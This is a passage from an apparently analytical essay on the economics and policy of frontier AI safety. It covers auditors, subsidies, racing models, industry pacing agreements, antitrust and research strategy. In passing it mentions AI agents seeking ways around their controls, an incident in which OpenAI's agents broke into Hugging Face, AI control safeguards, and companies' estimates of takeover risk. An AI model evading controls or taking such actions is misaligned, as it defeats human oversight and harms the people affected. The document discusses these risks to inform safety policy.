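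Developers who choose their own auditors may choose the most lenient firm. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested a remedy with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*. Normally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. In the experimental group, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and checked their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

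Auditing AI would be harder than measuring smoke, and few people outside the leading companies know enough to do it. But the experiment suggests that who chooses and pays the auditor matters a great deal. The White House accord of September 2026 also provides for outside auditors, though it is voluntary.

### Tax credits and government contracts

A subsidy lowers the cost of a measure instead of penalizing developers for leaving it out. In case C, a tax credit for slightly more than half of the $50 million cost would make the measure profitable. The government would spend a little over $25 million to prevent $500 million of harm, which is a good bargain if the estimate of harm is right.

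Such a credit also pays for work that companies would have done anyway. A 20 percent credit on the roughly $390 million that Anthropic may have spent on safety research in the first half of 2026 would cost taxpayers $78 million, even if the company did no extra research. A credit only for spending above the previous year's level would waste less. Either version would encourage companies to relabel capability research as safety research.

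Government contracts that require a safeguard can raise the developer's revenue enough to pay for it, as demand from large businesses could in case C. The government would have to require the safeguard across the developer's products, because otherwise the developer could sell the government a protected version and leave the public one unchanged. A contract also has no effect on a developer that doesn't want government business.

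Penalties can influence such a developer, but they can also discourage useful innovation. According to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), Han and colleagues (2021) compared taxes on unsafe development with subsidies for safe development. Both lowered risk under some conditions, but only the taxes could hold back useful innovation too much.

### When cheaper computing power makes AI safer

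Governments could also subsidise computing power itself, which developers need for both safety research and more capable models. Jensen and colleagues model developers who race for a prize and divide the computing power they buy between the two. More spending on performance improves a developer's chance of winning, while more spending on safety lowers the chance of a disaster that costs everyone. In simplified notation, each developer's results are:

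**performance = B × (computing for performance)^β**

**safety = A × (computing for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ**

Safety here means the odds of not causing a disaster, so a value of 4 means odds of four to one, or an 80 percent chance of no disaster. A and B measure how productive each kind of work is, and α and β measure how quickly it improves with more computing power. The most important number is θ, which measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance rises.

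When the developers are identical, cheaper computing power makes a disaster less likely if θ is below α/β, and more likely if θ is above it. Suppose α and β are both one half, so the dividing line is 1, and a subsidy lets a developer use four times as much computing power, divided as before. Performance doubles, and the effect on safety depends on θ:

| θ | Chance of avoiding a disaster, before | After |
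|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 85% |
| 1.0 | 80% | 80% |
| 1.5 | 80% | 74% |

It is still unclear which row describes real AI systems. Jensen and colleagues point to Anthropic's early finding that larger models could be trained to be both helpful and harmless, which suggests a low θ for ordinary assistants. θ may not be low for agents that can work for days and look for ways around their controls, and misjudging which row applies would do the most harm with these systems.

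The effect of subsidising only one developer depends on the size of the subsidy. A large enough subsidy puts that developer so far ahead that its rivals hardly matter, and it can afford to spend heavily on safety. A smaller subsidy may make safety worse, because the favoured developer improves its performance and its rival cuts corners on safety to keep up.

Suppose one company is more careful than its rival because it believes safety is harder to achieve. In this model, subsidising the careful company works reliably only if the rival is far less careful and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. If the company is more careful because it expects a greater loss from a disaster, subsidising the rival is often better. The subsidy gives the rival a lead, which takes some pressure off it, and the careful company refuses to lower its standards very far in response.

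These results come from solving the model for many combinations of numbers, not from a mathematical proof. They also assume that a company values performance only as a way to win. A company that wanted more powerful AI for its own sake might use even a huge subsidy to build it. The safest lesson for a government is to attach conditions to its subsidies. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts that give a developer cheap computing power in return for committing to a level of safety, which a general discount on chips doesn't require.

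### A required share for safety research

A government could instead require developers to use a minimum share of their computing power for safety. Gan works out what such a rule might achieve under the same assumptions as in the three-company race (an 18-month takeoff and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe). The developer initially gives 5 percent of its computing power to safety and 45 percent to customers.

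Suppose the regulator is willing to let customers lose 11.5 percent of the service they would have received in that period, or about two months' worth. If the extra safety work comes entirely out of customers' share, a constant safety share can rise to 14.8 percent, leaving customers with 35.2 percent. Doing more of the safety work early, for the same total loss of service, would be better still because early discoveries protect every later stage. With that timing, the chance of catastrophe falls to 51 percent. If the starting risk is 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent.

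Taking the computing power from customers doesn't delay new models. A developer would lose some current business but wouldn't fall behind its competitors, so it might resist the rule less than it would resist a slowdown. Whether taking from customers or from research removes more danger for the same loss of service depends on how many research computers can switch to serving customers at the end of the takeoff period. If all of them can, taking from customers removes about a third more danger than taking from research. If none of them can, taking from research removes about a third more.

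A regulator would have to choose the required share before knowing how well safety research works. In Gan's tests, not knowing this makes the outcome only slightly worse, as long as safety research does not also speed up capability research. But developers prefer safety research that also improves performance, so a company could meet its quota with work that improves its products and brings dangerous systems closer.

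Token compliance is a greater problem with a required share for safety research than with watermarks. An outsider with a detector can test whether a text carries a mark, but only someone who understands the research can tell whether an experiment is about safety. The requirement would set how much a developer must spend but not what the public gets for it, so it would need auditors who could look inside the company.

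### Do rules protect the largest developers?

Critics who accuse established developers of using regulation to shut out competitors can point out that compliance often costs a small company about as much as a large one. A compliance cost of $5 million a year would be 0.03 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, but 10 percent of the annual revenue of a start-up that earned $50 million.

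On September 9, 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*). National rules could save a large company money if they replaced differing state laws. Asking for them could also help OpenAI's reputation after the Hugging Face break-in.

A less cynical explanation for the same request is that OpenAI had just paused some of its training while competitors carried on, and a rule for everyone would spare it that disadvantage, as in case B. OpenAI's conduct on watermarking fits this explanation. It did not watermark ChatGPT's text while it could lose users to rivals that left theirs unmarked. It signed the EU's code along with Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, then did what the law required in Europe and little more elsewhere.

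A rule's details are better evidence of its likely effects than its supporters' motives are. SB 53 applies its main duties to developers that earn more than $500 million a year and train models with very large amounts of computing power, so it does little to keep a new company out. The AI Act caps fines for small and medium-sized companies at the lower of its two limits instead of the higher. These provisions weaken the objection that such rules keep new companies out, but they also mean weaker rules for a small company that builds something dangerous.

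A rule can also favour the leading developers by requiring only what they already do. A duty to publish a safety framework puts little burden on OpenAI, because it has had one for years. OpenAI's support for regulation would be better evidence of good faith if it backed a rule that let an outside auditor delay its next release.

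## Can developers hold each other to costly safety by agreement?

Developers can hold each other to a safety measure by agreement if all of them gain when everyone adopts it and each can tell who has broken the agreement. By December 2026, the leading American companies had made several promises to each other, to the public and to the White House, but none of these promises limited how fast they could develop more capable AI.

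### What an agreement can change

Case B, in which the measure is profitable only if rivals also adopt it, shows why developers would sign an agreement and why they might break it. Suppose there are two developers. If only one adopts the measure, it loses $40 million of business to the other. The table shows one developer's result in millions of dollars.

| | Rival adopts the measure | Rival skips it |
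|---|---|---|
| Developer adopts the measure | +15 | −25 |
| Developer skips it | +40 | 0 |

Both developers do better if both adopt the measure than if both skip it. But each gains another $25 million by skipping it, whatever its rival does, so a promise alone is not enough. The agreement can still hold if the two expect to deal with each other for years and a breach by either one ends the agreement immediately. Cheating then brings in $40 million once, while keeping the promise brings in $15 million a year, which adds up to more by the third year. If the rival took two years to notice, cheating would bring in $80 million, and keeping the promise would take six years to bring in more.

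In case C, each developer loses $25 million even when every rival adopts the measure, so there is no shared gain for an agreement to protect. Developers might still sign one to improve their reputations or to head off a law that would cost them more. But each would then want to do as little as possible, and they would have little reason to police each other, because no customers change supplier in case C and so nobody would lose business when another signatory cheated.

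### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell and colleagues derive their five factors from what a developer expects to gain by keeping or breaking an agreement. It keeps the agreement if

**p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d**

where p is the chance that the rival keeps it too. The other letters are the four results in the table above: a if both keep the agreement, b if only this developer does, c if only the rival does, and d if neither does.

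With the figures in the table, a developer in a one-off agreement would expect to make $25 million less by keeping it than by breaking it, however sure it was that its rival would keep it. Suppose customers deserted a developer that broke its word, reducing its gain from $40 million to $5 million. The developer would then keep the agreement if it was more than 71 percent sure that its rival would. If something also cut its loss from being the only one to keep the agreement from $25 million to $5 million, it would need to be more than 33 percent sure.

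| Factor | Meaning | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each developer expects the others to keep the agreement | Weak |
| Shared upside | Everyone gains a lot if all keep it | Moderate |
| Low exposure | Keeping it while others break it costs little | Weak, except for short delays |
| Low advantage | Breaking it while others keep it gains little | Weak |
| Shared downside | Everyone loses a lot if nobody keeps it | Strong, especially since July |

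These ratings are rough judgements. Trust is weak partly because OpenAI never provided the computing power it promised for safety research and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. When Amodei called for slower development in September, the heads of OpenAI and xAI, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, expressed support. But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the whole plan.

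The shared benefit could be large. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei believes an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical capability levels, could greatly reduce the risk. That depends on researchers using the time well, which isn't guaranteed.

The longer a developer delays alone, the more it risks. Anthropic could withstand its six-week delay, but a year's delay might drive customers away for good. A developer that slows down alone also gets less safety in return for what it gives up. In Gan's three-company model, one company's restraint achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would.

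A company could gain a lot by cheating on an agreement because the leading companies are so closely matched. Askell and colleagues expect close competitors to find cooperation harder, and AI that helps to build its successors could turn a small lead into a bigger one. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* recalls the 1975 Asilomar conference, which did much to keep research on new DNA technologies from outpacing the understanding of their risks. But the competitors at Asilomar were scientists, and companies chasing large profits rarely hold back.

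One developer's accident can hurt the others, as Anthropic told its investors. The Hugging Face break-in made this shared risk easier to see. Altman afterwards said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

### When two rivals would slow down

Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, ask in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government making them do so. Each firm in their model chooses its speed of development at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Its profit at any time is

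**exp(αA − βB)**

where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. The number α measures how quickly a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β how quickly its rival's progress lowers it. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

A safety threshold marks how much capability the world can handle safely. It rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, as safety research and institutions improve. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. If either goes above it, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Firms that pace keep to the threshold and advance at speed g.

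The simplest case has a constant hazard: the yearly risk of disaster, λ, is the same however far above the threshold the leading firm goes. Racing together makes profits grow at a rate of α − β, and pacing together at g(α − β). If r is the rate at which firms discount future profits and each starts with a profit of 1, the two outcomes are worth

**pacing together: 1 / (r − g(α − β))**

**racing together: 1 / (r + λ − (α − β))**

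Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

**λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)**

The right-hand side is the growth that firms give up by pacing. If α − β is 0.2 and g is 0.5, the hazard must be at least 0.10, or roughly a 10 percent chance of disaster a year. If safety work speeds up and g rises to 0.8, a hazard of 0.04 is enough, because firms then give up less growth by pacing.

This comparison shows which outcome both firms would prefer, but they may act differently. To predict their behaviour, Fudenberg and Koh solve for equilibria and find two cutoffs. Firms cannot sustain permanent pacing below the lower cutoff, which is the same (1 − g)(α − β). Racing remains an equilibrium up to the upper cutoff, (1 − g)α. The table uses α = 0.5 and β = 0.3.

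| Speed of safety progress (g) | Hazard at which only racing lasts | Hazard at which either can last | Hazard at which only pacing lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Below 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.25 | Above 0.25 |
| 0.8 | Below 0.04 | 0.04 to 0.10 | Above 0.10 |

The cutoffs differ because a firm loses more by slowing down alone than by slowing down with its rival. When both firms slow down, each loses some growth but also suffers less from the other's progress. A firm that slows down alone gets no such relief, and it gains little safety because its rival soon catches up and goes above the threshold. In the middle range, each firm therefore races or paces depending on which it expects the other to do. An agreement could help most here, by giving both firms a reason to expect the outcome they prefer.

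Firms may still agree to too little safety. If the hazard is 0.08 and g is 0.5, both firms prefer to race, although the chance of a disaster within five years is about one in three. They count only their own lost profits, so for them this is case C, and neither would gain from an agreement.

Pacing also becomes less attractive if the firms are already far above the threshold, since they must then pause and wait for safety to catch up. If the hazard is 0.15, g is 0.5 and firms discount future profits at 30 percent a year, they would wait at most about a year. If safety needed longer, they would race, even though they would have paced if they had started at the threshold.

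Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs but may not stop the race. At a hazard of 0.07, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 moves the firms from the range where only racing can last to the range where restraint can too, so they might keep racing. With a constant hazard, both cutoffs fall to zero as g approaches 1, so racing eventually stops being an equilibrium.

Racing can survive if the hazard instead grows in proportion to how far the firms are above the threshold. When safety advances almost as fast as the firms can, racing takes them above the threshold only slowly, so they gain little by it but also add little danger. With the same 30 percent discount rate and α at 0.5, racing remains possible however close g gets to 1, as long as each year's worth of full-speed progress above the threshold adds less than about 5 percentage points to the yearly hazard.

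### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

The firms described above can see each other's capabilities immediately. Real developers have internal models that competitors know little about, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that see a rival's model only when it is deployed, after a fixed delay. A firm that breaks its promise can then race for the whole delay before its rival responds, and it keeps the lead it has built.

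Whether pacing is sustainable depends on the hazard and on how long models stay hidden. With α at 0.5, β at 0.3, g at 0.5 and a 30 percent discount rate, pacing is sustainable at a hazard of 0.15 if models stay hidden for no more than about 22 months. At a hazard of 0.11, the limit is about four months. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is sustainable however long models stay hidden, because a firm would not want to race even if its rival did.

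A safety measure can therefore make an agreement harder to keep. A developer that holds back a dangerous model for months protects the public, but unless it discloses the model, competitors know less about how far ahead it is. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could solve this problem. The evaluators would have to be free to tell competitors or the public what they find.

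In the model, both firms know exactly where the safety threshold is and how fast it moves. Real developers disagree about both, and a developer that considers its next AI system safe may think it is keeping an agreement that its rival believes it has broken.

### What developers have promised each other

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework, define the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. The companies set their own limits, and no outside body could penalise them for exceeding those limits.

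The leading American developers published safety frameworks. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, accepted that such commitments were often vague, and compared them to the first version of a product, which a company improves as it learns. By that standard, revising a framework is not in itself a failure. But OpenAI added an exception for when competitors are less careful, and Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause. Both changes made it easier to carry on when stopping would be expensive.

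The open letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on July 28, 2026, committed no company to anything, so outsiders had nothing to check. In it, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the American government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary, according to Fortune (2026). They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. IFP, a Washington think tank, finds three claims in the letter: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would be dangerous, and the option to slow down is worth having. Someone could accept all three without wanting anyone to slow down yet.

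Amodei went further on September 12 in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators permanent access to its systems, similar to an employee's. They check whether it follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law requires it.
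3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, doing that without slowing research would lengthen the delay that makes cheating attractive.

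By December, the evaluators had some access but apparently not as much as the two companies had promised. Mowshowitz blames the companies' need to protect intellectual property, and the cost and inconvenience of letting outsiders in. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Those supervisors have legal powers, but AI companies can so far decide what their evaluators see.

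The evaluators' independence is also in dispute. Amodei suggested METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies. *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an opinion article in The American Conservative, objects that one of METR's funders, Open Philanthropy, was co-founded by Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and wrote the 2024 defence of early safety commitments. The article also claims that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. If so, Anthropic has chosen and is paying its own inspector, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did.

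The White House Accord on Super Intelligence involves more companies but provides for less access. Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on September 29. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It covers companies' supervision of their models but not the speed of development.

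The signatories met administration officials on December 3 and agreed on dates, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for introducing internal controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls, and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

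So by early December the accord had produced a timetable but little that an outsider could inspect. The companies are due to hire auditors a month before they have to settle the minimum standards. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*, they plan to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, and acknowledge that auditing standards still need work. Desai (2026), who runs a company that sells such assessments, asks in *Schellman CEO* who will audit the auditors. Even with that interest, her question is fair, because no government agency has a duty to check the auditors' work.

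Experience in older industries suggests that safety agreements may work better with government backing. Askell and colleagues compare Responsible Care, a safety programme run by American chemical companies, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants for their owners. Experts generally consider the nuclear programme more successful, possibly because the federal nuclear regulator can monitor it and impose penalties. The White House was considering giving its accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Legal force would make the accord more like the nuclear programme.

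### The antitrust problem

Developers that agreed to slow down together could break American competition law. According to an article in Lawfare, a coordinated pause may be the industry's most valuable safety measure, but it is also the form of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, including those to fix prices or limit output, without weighing any justification. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the American law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could treat an agreement to slow development as a limit on output. If the court saw no other purpose in the agreement, a good safety reason would probably not make it lawful. A court would view a joint investment in safety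 research very differently if each company set its own timetable.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) assesses four versions of a pause that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. In each version, a model failing a test for dangerous capabilities triggers the pause.

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
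| Developers sign a contract to pause when any of their models fails | High |
| One auditor tests everyone's models, and each developer promises the auditor to pause when any model fails | Uncertain, though objective tests might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason |
| A law requires the pause | None |

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can pace without a contract by watching and responding to each other. Felstead notes that American courts do not treat such tacit coordination as an illegal agreement. Evaluators could therefore support pacing by publishing their findings, with less legal risk than a contract would carry. But if they privately passed commercial secrets between competitors, that exchange could itself break the law.

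Existing antitrust exemptions help only partly. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection, but Holland & Knight consider it incomplete for pacing agreements. Felstead suggests clearer guidance from regulators and new legislation modelled on existing laws for joint research and information sharing. Amodei's essay mentions government mediation or antitrust waivers. A promise from the current administration not to sue would not be enough, because state attorneys general and private companies can also bring antitrust cases.

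One reason to keep any antitrust exemption narrow is that a price war is also a collective action problem, as Askell and colleagues point out, and customers benefit when companies fail to solve it. The American Conservative argues that pacing would create a cartel that protects Anthropic and other established companies from newcomers. Congress could reduce that danger by exempting shared test results, incident reports and pauses that follow a published test, while keeping agreements to fix prices or divide up customers illegal.

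### Rivals abroad

An agreement among American companies would not bind Chinese ones, and Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown because he fears losing ground to China. Amodei also insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies.

If China does not take part, American companies can delay their models by at most the length of their lead before they lose it. Suppose they are 12 months ahead and slow to half speed while their Chinese competitors stay at full speed. The lead shrinks by half a month every month and disappears after two years. By then, American models are 12 months behind where they would otherwise have been. The delay of a year or two that Amodei hopes for therefore requires a lead at least that long, a way to slow Chinese developers, or China's participation. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does, so he has less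 reason to worry about a pause.

Amodei would protect the lead by restricting exports of advanced chips and preventing theft of American models. Those measures could let American developers slow down without losing the lead, but they also make agreement with China harder. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance. A Chinese official who shares that view would see little reason to trust an American offer to slow down together.

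After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). These arrangements could help contain an accident, but they don't limit development or provide for inspections. IFP recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare ways of verifying compliance.

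Verification would be harder between countries than between companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have already hesitated to give evaluators full access at home, and governments would worry about revealing military or commercial secrets to each other's inspectors. Without inspections, a country could hide a faster programme from another country for longer than a company could hide one from a competitor in the same city.

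## How should technical research and policy work be combined?

Technical research can make a safety measure cheap enough to require and provide tests that show whether developers are using it. Policy can then keep developers from using the gain to build more powerful systems. Which research should come first depends on how developers decide which safety measures to adopt, and people who want safer AI disagree about that.

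### Four research strategies

The main strategies make different assumptions about developers:

- Look for techniques that sell themselves, as AE Studio recommends. This works if the safety that customers pay for carries over to serious risks, and if developers don't cancel the benefit by building more dangerous systems.
- Fund the research that companies neglect. This assumes that companies will pay for commercially useful safety work anyway, and that somebody will later get them to use the rest.
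- Make costly measures cheap. This assumes that developers will give up something for safety, but not much.
- Build the tests and verification methods that rules need. This assumes that governments or rivals will eventually demand more safety, and that they can enforce only what they can check.

Technical research and policy work compete for the same researchers and money. They also depend on each other, since a neglected technique is of little use if no developer has a reason to adopt it.

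### Which research will companies neglect?

The talk *Sociotechnical AI safety* gives the basic case for funding neglected work, which is that companies have too little incentive to invest in preventing human extinction because it is a common good. A funder who agrees still has to work out what research the companies will fund on their own.

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, the AI researcher Critch (2020) tried to predict this. He rated each of ten research areas out of 10 for how much it helps to prevent human extinction or something comparably bad. He also rated how neglected each area was in 2015 and 2020, and how neglected he expected it to be in 2030. A high neglect score means technical progress has fallen far short of what is needed, even if the topic is fashionable. He calls the scores entirely subjective and gave almost no weight to other researchers'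 opinions. The table shows five of the ten areas.

| Research area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning (teaching AI what people want) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Robustness (working reliably in unfamiliar conditions) | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Avoiding side effects | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability (tracing harm to those responsible) | 8 | 7 | 5 |

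Critch gave the lowest helpfulness ratings to the two areas with the strongest commercial appeal. Companies need systems to be robust before they can sell them, so he expected progress in robustness mainly to bring products to market sooner. He made the same criticism of alignment research in general. If developers can release powerful systems earlier, governments have less time to negotiate treaties on their use.

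Paul Christiano, replying to Critch on the same forum, questioned the assumption that developers release a system as soon as its reliability reaches a fixed level. Under that assumption, better research only brings the release date forward. But developers may weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed. Suppose a developer releases a system when its reliability and speed scores add up to 150, and both are now 70. If ordinary progress raises both equally, the developer will release the system when each score reaches 75. If robustness research adds 10 points to reliability, the developer will release the system immediately with a reliability of 80, so the public gets a safer system sooner. Critch answered that reliability matters so much in real decisions that he could treat it as roughly the only factor.

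Christiano also defended alignment research, arguing that developers who can better control their AI systems' goals are less likely to cause a disaster in which those systems pursue goals nobody wants. If he is right, this research can be valuable even though companies would pay for some of it. An outside funder would then need to ask how much its money adds, as well as whether the topic is neglected.

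### How the forecasts have held up

The evidence for Critch's forecasts is indirect. He predicted progress and commercial interest, not budgets, and 2030 is still more than three years away. Developers also publish little about how they divide safety spending between research areas. *Have we already lost?*, a 2026 essay, notes that most developers' safety teams still exist and many have grown, but this growth doesn't show what the new staff work on.

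Critch's forecast for preference learning has held. Training on preferences became a routine part of building language models, although this was easy to predict because he already considered the area well covered in 2020. Robustness has also attracted commercial work. The closest example is resistance to prompt injection, where Anthropic has reported large improvements. However, defending against a deliberate attacker is only part of what Critch meant by robustness.

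Interpretability is moving in the direction he predicted, but it's unclear how far. He expected companies to invest in it because developers who understood their systems could improve them faster, and he thought it would become a crucial bottleneck for many products. Anthropic now uses it to investigate models before release, but it is some way from being a bottleneck.

The predictions of continued neglect look reasonable too. Critch was especially worried about harm to outsiders that arises when several AI systems interact, because courts find it harder to punish harm that has no single culprit. Delaney and colleagues found no papers by the three leading developers on such risks, but their count stops in July 2024. The break-in at Hugging Face has since given developers a strong reason to study the problem. All the agents in that attack belonged to OpenAI, so it was easy to say who was responsible,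 but it would have been much harder if the agents had come from five companies.

AI accountability has changed more in law than in research. In 2020, Critch complained that a company could build almost any algorithm in private, while a drug company had to follow safety rules and accept outside audits before it could work with viruses. The EU and California now regulate the most capable models. But the companies that signed the White House accord acknowledged in December 2026 that auditing standards still needed work, so Critch's forecast that accountability research would be moderately neglected seems about right.

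### Research that lets governments ask for more

Critch thinks computer scientists can help humanity survive most by preparing for what he calls governance demands, which are social and political pressures on companies to produce or avoid some effect on society, as distinct from what customers want. A legislature will usually require something only if it looks technically possible. Companies can call a demand unreasonable if the necessary technique is ten years away, but that objection is much weaker if researchers have already published a working version or one company is using it.

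OpenAI and Google both had working text watermarks before the EU's duty to mark text took effect, so nobody could plausibly claim that marking text was impossible. Published techniques can similarly make it harder for a defendant in a negligence case to claim that a precaution was impossible.

Critch warns researchers not to exaggerate how well their solutions work, even to win support for a good rule. A legislature that requires a technique because of inflated claims may get a measure that doesn't protect anyone, and it will trust researchers less next time.

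He values interpretability partly because it could help companies and countries cooperate. If they could see enough of how each other's AI systems work, they would more easily agree on limits and check that everyone was keeping to them. Verification is one of the main obstacles to an agreement between the United States and China, so this use of interpretability could matter more than any commercial one.

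Daniel Filan, another AI researcher, objected that many demands for accountability are unjust or do little for safety. Established companies may shape the rules to keep out newcomers, and legislators may regulate activities they don't understand. Filan wanted researchers to work only on demands that deserve support. Critch, who had praised the EU's data protection law, replied that it was valuable because it started a process by which governments decide what companies' systems may do. But a poor first rule can be hard to replace, so researchers have good reason to check who wrote a demand before helping to meet it.

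### Spending more on the most dangerous tasks

A developer can lower the price of a safety measure by using it only where it matters most. Gooen (2026), in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, considers safeguards that make a task 100 times as expensive, such as extensive checking by other models. The extra cost to the whole system is

**share of tasks covered × (cost multiplier − 1)**

Total costs rise by about 10 percent if the safeguard covers one task in 1,000, and nearly double if it covers one in 100. Gooen suggests starting with tasks that are obviously critical, such as work on new frontier models, and redesigning other processes so that only a few steps are dangerous. Companies already do something similar when they let only a few trusted employees use the bank account.

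How much this improves safety depends mostly on finding the right tasks. Suppose the safeguard removes 99 percent of the danger from every task it covers. If those tasks carry 90 percent of the total danger, about 11 percent remains. If they carry only half, about 51 percent remains, and even a perfect safeguard would leave 50 percent. Gooen accepts that the idea would fail if danger were spread widely across tasks, but doesn't expect that. An AI system with harmful goals might also act on them during work that looked routine.

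Even a 10 percent increase in costs could be too much for a company whose customers can easily switch to a cheaper rival. Gooen suggests that some decisions in AI development could be reserved for expensive, vetted agents, perhaps with government approval. If the law required this of every developer, none would lose business by complying.

### When cheaper techniques get adopted

*Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, published by Redwood Research in July 2026, helps explain when it is enough to reduce the usefulness developers lose by adopting safety measures. In Buck Shlegeris's model, a developer gives up some usefulness in return for safety, and the amount it is willing to give up is its safety budget. Outsiders can improve safety by inventing techniques that provide more of it for the same loss of usefulness, or by persuading the developer to accept a larger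 loss.

Shlegeris thinks the model fits two kinds of developer. One shares the concerns of safety advocates but has to hurry, perhaps because a less careful competitor is a year behind. The other cares less, but will make limited concessions to keep valuable employees who might otherwise leave. If those employees understand the risks and can choose the concessions, they will pick the measures that provide the most safety within that limit. Both kinds of developer will therefore use a better technique when researchers invent one.

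The model fails when the pressure comes from people with other beliefs or priorities. Suppose a developer is willing to spend $10 million on safety. Isolating its AI agents from outside networks would cost $12 million and prevent $100 million of expected harm. A detailed public report would cost $8 million and prevent $20 million, so the developer publishes the report. Researchers then lower the cost of isolation to $9 million. The developer still can't afford both measures. If it wants the most safety for its money, it switches to isolation and prevents five times as much harm. If it only wants to satisfy critics who have asked for a report, it has no reason to switch, so the research doesn't reduce the expected harm.

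For that second developer, outsiders need to be able to understand a measure, want it and check it. Redwood Research lists all three as part of political feasibility, along with the cost to the developer, which may matter less. Regulators must also choose measures in advance, while companies lobby to change the wording. Shlegeris therefore favours techniques that still work when a company adopts them without much enthusiasm. He has liked AI control partly for this reason, since outsiders can test a set of safeguards more reliably than they can test a model's intentions.

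A law could in principle cap the yearly risk of an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, and let each company choose the cheapest measures that keep it below the limit. Shlegeris doubts that this will happen, because he expects companies to impose takeover risks of around 10 or 20 percent a year and thinks a government that believed those figures would take far more drastic action than a cap. If a country did adopt such a rule, he would expect the companies' official risk estimates to be too low.

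Shlegeris has also become more interested in pushing AI companies to make larger sacrifices, and less enthusiastic about working on techniques that require little of them. He still expects such techniques, used by a few concerned people inside the companies, to be an important source of safety. But he worries that seeing the problem from the companies' side led him to concentrate on what people with little influence could achieve. His judgement carries some weight because he spent years on the earlier approach, although he has not yet fully explained the change.

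### Rules in the two-firm race

The race between two firms shows how research and rules can work together. Without a rule, each firm raises its performance until it has a one-in-three chance of causing a disaster, even if safety technology improves. That chance is the firm's performance multiplied by k, the risk that each unit of performance adds. If k is 0.01 and a regulator caps the chance at 20 percent, the highest performance allowed is 20. Both firms will raise their performance to that limit, because each would still gain by going higher.

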